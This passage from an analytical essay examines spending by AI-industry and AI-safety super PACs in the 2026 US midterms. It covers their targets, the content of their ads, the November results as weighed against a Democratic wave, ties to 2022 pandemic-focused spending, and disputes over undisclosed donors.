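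Guardrails Alliance used a simpler rule, opposing candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reported in early October that the group would spend $1.2 million against two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez in Los Angeles. It later added Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and Laurie Buckhout, a Republican running for the House in North Carolina.

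Tomorrow Together began by spending $4 million against the vulnerable House Republicans Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that it then spent $2.5 million on ads against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas.

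Flynn's rivals spent almost nothing to make his backers' money an issue, while the new groups paid to make candidates' backers an issue in races where they had no candidate of their own. Tomorrow Together's roughly $1 million per House seat is close to the $935,705 that Protect Our Future spent attacking Salinas.

### What the advertisements said

Public First did mention AI in supporting Bores. One ad described him as a computer engineer who had seen the danger of unregulated AI and written the RAISE Act to hold big technology companies accountable. Viewers could see why a group concerned with AI might want him in Congress, whereas Oregonians could not have worked out Protect Our Future's motive from ads about Flynn and Medicare.

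Elsewhere the network often avoided the subject of AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns by groups on both sides. In Texas, ads for Carlos De La Cruz from Public First's Republican arm appealed to Trump's supporters, and ads for Colin Allred from its Democratic arm appealed to Trump's opponents. These ads did not mention AI. An ad for Maloy quoted Trump saying that she "will never let you down".

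The industry side did the same thing in Oregon. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent $292,419 supporting Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman whose district includes Eugene. The spending included an ad that praised her for standing up to pharmaceutical companies and fighting for local jobs. Hoyle had opposed attempts to stop states from regulating AI, while Leading the Future had supported them. Her spokesman first told Transformer that she had not sought the endorsement, then that the super PAC had spent nothing on her as far as the campaign knew. After Leading the Future heard about the inquiry, Hoyle said the group was building a broader coalition on regulation, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future — then backtracked*. She won her primary easily, so the ads probably made little difference.

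Leading the Future took this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, whose 2024 ads were about whatever voters in a district already cared about. Carson has explained Public First's approach differently. According to Political Bytes (2026), which summarised a news report, he argued that voters' worries about the cost of living are also about whether the economy works for ordinary people or only for technology billionaires. That argument could explain an ad about prices, but not one about loyalty to Trump.

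Klee, who had criticised Flynn for campaigning on pandemics, would probably have approved of ads like these. They work best for candidates voters already know, such as sitting members of Congress, because the ads don't need to introduce them. The drawback is that winners owe voters nothing on AI. A senator who wins on ads about Trump has no more reason than before to think that supporting AI regulation is popular at home.

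Guardrails Alliance said it wanted to make AI money "politically toxic". Tomorrow Together wanted Republicans to answer for siding with the AI industry, and its founders were betting that voters were angrier about AI than either party realised. Groups like these have to mention AI for their attacks to make sense.

### The results in November

Before the general election, Public First had backed candidates in 11 primaries and won every one except Bores's, according to a July CNBC report that Rep. Lieu's office republished. Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won, one had lost and two were still to face voters. Both groups won nearly all their races because they mostly avoided each other and often supported favourites. Many of Protect Our Future's 15 winners, out of 18 candidates, were also favourites.

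The general election on 3 November went as follows, by Gage's account:

| Group | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Public First's Democrats | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | None listed |
| Public First's Republicans | Pete Ricketts | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer |
| Targets of Tomorrow Together | None | Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden, Bresnahan |
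| Targets of Guardrails Alliance | None | Husted, Flint, Feely, Buckhout, Gomez |

The last two groups can claim that all 11 of their targets lost. Husted is on both lists, so the 11 targets are ten people, nine of them Republicans.

Leading the Future's network lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. It spent the most in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs put $4.8 million behind the Republican senator Darline Graham (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network also backed Flint and Buckhout, whom Guardrails Alliance attacked, so their defeats count both as failures for Leading the Future and as successes for Guardrails Alliance.

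### Why the wave makes these results hard to read

By early December 2026, Democrats had won 260 House seats and taken nine Senate seats from Republicans in the midterms, according to The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*, a strongly partisan article that takes its financial figures from a new FEC filing. Trump's super PAC spent $471 million but did not prevent these gains. The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives' Biggest Night in a Generation* reports that Democrats gained five Senate seats in states Trump had won by double digits in 2024.

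In a year like that, Public First's pattern of winning Democrats and losing Republicans is what anyone would expect if its ads had no effect at all. The same applies to attacks on vulnerable Republicans. Suppose each of the nine Republican targets had a 90% chance of losing without any attack ads. If the races were independent, all nine would have lost 39% of the time:

0.9⁹ = 0.39.

With a 75% chance in each race, a clean sweep would have happened about 8% of the time. The true figure is higher in both cases, because a wave moves all the races in the same direction. A clean sweep is therefore weak evidence that the attacks worked, and Kalla and Broockman's findings on general elections give little reason to assume that they did.

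Gomez's loss is the most interesting case because he is a Democrat, so the swing against Republicans cannot explain it. He lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist, but left-wing challengers also did well elsewhere that year. One race cannot show whether the ads, Leading the Future's support or the general mood hurt him.

Voters disliked parts of the AI industry. They voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and 56% said in NBC's exit poll that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders — tech won the midterms* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze, cites a New York Times/Siena survey in which the subject ranked 19th among voters' issues. Both can be true, since a voter can call many things a major factor while ranking most of them far below the economy. Local opposition to data centers has a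 lot to do with electricity bills, noise and water, so it is not the same as support for the safety rules Public First wants.

Both networks seem to have noticed the change in mood and spent less. A few days before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* that both had largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections.

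A fairer test would compare the targets with Republicans in similar seats whom nobody attacked over AI. If the targets did two or three points worse than the others relative to how their districts usually vote, the ads may have contributed. This would not be conclusive, because the groups may have chosen to attack candidates who were already losing support.

The wave is not a problem in primaries. Public First's primary wins came in races where it spent less than $2 million. It exceeded Protect Our Future's spending on Flynn for only one candidate, who lost.

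### People and names from 2022

The organisers of these groups do not seem to have presented them as a response to the Oregon race. The earlier example that Carson and others discuss is Fairshake, which had far more money and success than Protect Our Future. Doug Calidas, who works for an AI safety group, told the Los Angeles Times that Democrats and Republicans were scared of seeing Fairshake's methods again. Public First mostly drew lessons from the past about how to fight an industry. Some of its choices also fit the lessons Eth drew about local roots and political records, but its leaders have not said that they made those choices because of Flynn.

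Avital Balwit, Flynn's campaign manager, connects the two periods. She later joined Anthropic and became chief of staff to Amodei, who gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit. Balwit's job is not evidence that she was involved in either donation. The named donors are a broader link, since Transformer described them in the spring as connected to effective altruism and the AI safety community around San Francisco.

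Several of Protect Our Future's candidates also reappeared in 2026, on both sides:

- Foushee, Jobs and Democracy's second-largest beneficiary, faced attacks from her opponent over the money, and she won.
- Jared Moskowitz got over $300,000 from Leading the Future's network in his primary. Public First supported his Republican opponent, Singer, and lost.
- Rob Menendez had Leading the Future's endorsement, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) reported.
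- Bores had Protect Our Future's endorsement in 2022. The Los Angeles Times reports that it also spent $100,000 on his first race for the New York Assembly, a state contest that would not appear in federal records with its 18 House candidates.

The cases of Moskowitz and Menendez suggest that supporting candidates because of pandemics in 2022 did not make them allies on AI four years later. This is unsurprising, since Protect Our Future did not choose candidates for their views on AI, but donors who see a seat in Congress as a long-term investment should expect similar results.

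The $100,000 did Bores some harm. Leading the Future's network ran ads naming Bankman-Fried among the tech billionaires who had supported Bores, and one included the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" FTX's collapse had made such attacks likely.

### Undisclosed donors and company money

Critics of the new groups complained, as Oregonians had about Flynn's backers, that voters could not see who was paying and that the people paying had a business interest in the result.

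Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* made the first complaint after the first-quarter filings, by which time the nonprofit Public First Action had given the super PACs at least $5.5 million. Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top policy issue and wants AI companies to disclose more, so Transformer found it ironic that the group was hiding its own donors while its main opponent, Leading the Future, named all the donors to its super PAC. Leading the Future also funds a nonprofit that can conceal its donors, but that nonprofit was not its main way of influencing elections.

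Public First Action declined to comment on its donors as a matter of policy. Its spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was raising the public's call for safeguards in an election that opponents of regulation were "trying to buy". He explained why the group spends money but not why it hides its donors. Cohen, who had given under his own name, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard" and that he wanted to counteract the industry's spending. He is right that it is common, as OpenSecrets tracked over $1 billion of dark money in the 2024 elections.

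The undisclosed amounts are also much larger than in 2022. Justice Unites Us did not disclose the source of $846,000 until a week after the Oregon primary. Public First Action has given its super PACs at least $24.3 million and may never have to name its donors.

The second complaint concerns Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds Anthropic's money to that of OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, for a total of more than $180 million from a small group trying to shape the rules for its own industry. The center sees little difference between companies that want strong rules and those that want weak ones, because in its view both crowd out ordinary voters. Micah Lasher had made a similar argument on the night he beat Bores.

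Anthropic answers that the rules it is asking for would bind Anthropic too. It wants governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine companies and ultimately delay or block dangerous models. A company that only wanted to protect its profits would be unlikely to ask for that last power, although a well-funded developer might also cope with strict rules more easily than a smaller rival. Bankman-Fried's defenders had also pointed to his incentives, but many voters still distrusted the money.

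Supporters of regulation raised a different objection. A reader of Transformer's article argued that Public First was backing Trump-aligned conservatives who had no real commitment to AI safety, and alienating potential allies on the left by entering contested Democratic primaries. The November results partly support this criticism, since four of the five Republicans lost in a year of heavy Republican losses. Public First's leaders could reply that they chose a bipartisan strategy before anyone knew how large the Democratic wave would be, and that AI laws will eventually need Republican votes. Carson treated the results as a success, saying, "We showed our might."

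The Democratic Party has begun to respond to outside money of every kind. In November, its national committee announced that candidates who want to join the party's 2028 presidential debates must promise to denounce super PAC and nonprofit ads that support a candidate in the primary or attack a rival, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. The rule would not have applied to a House race like Flynn's, and it cannot stop a group from buying the ads.
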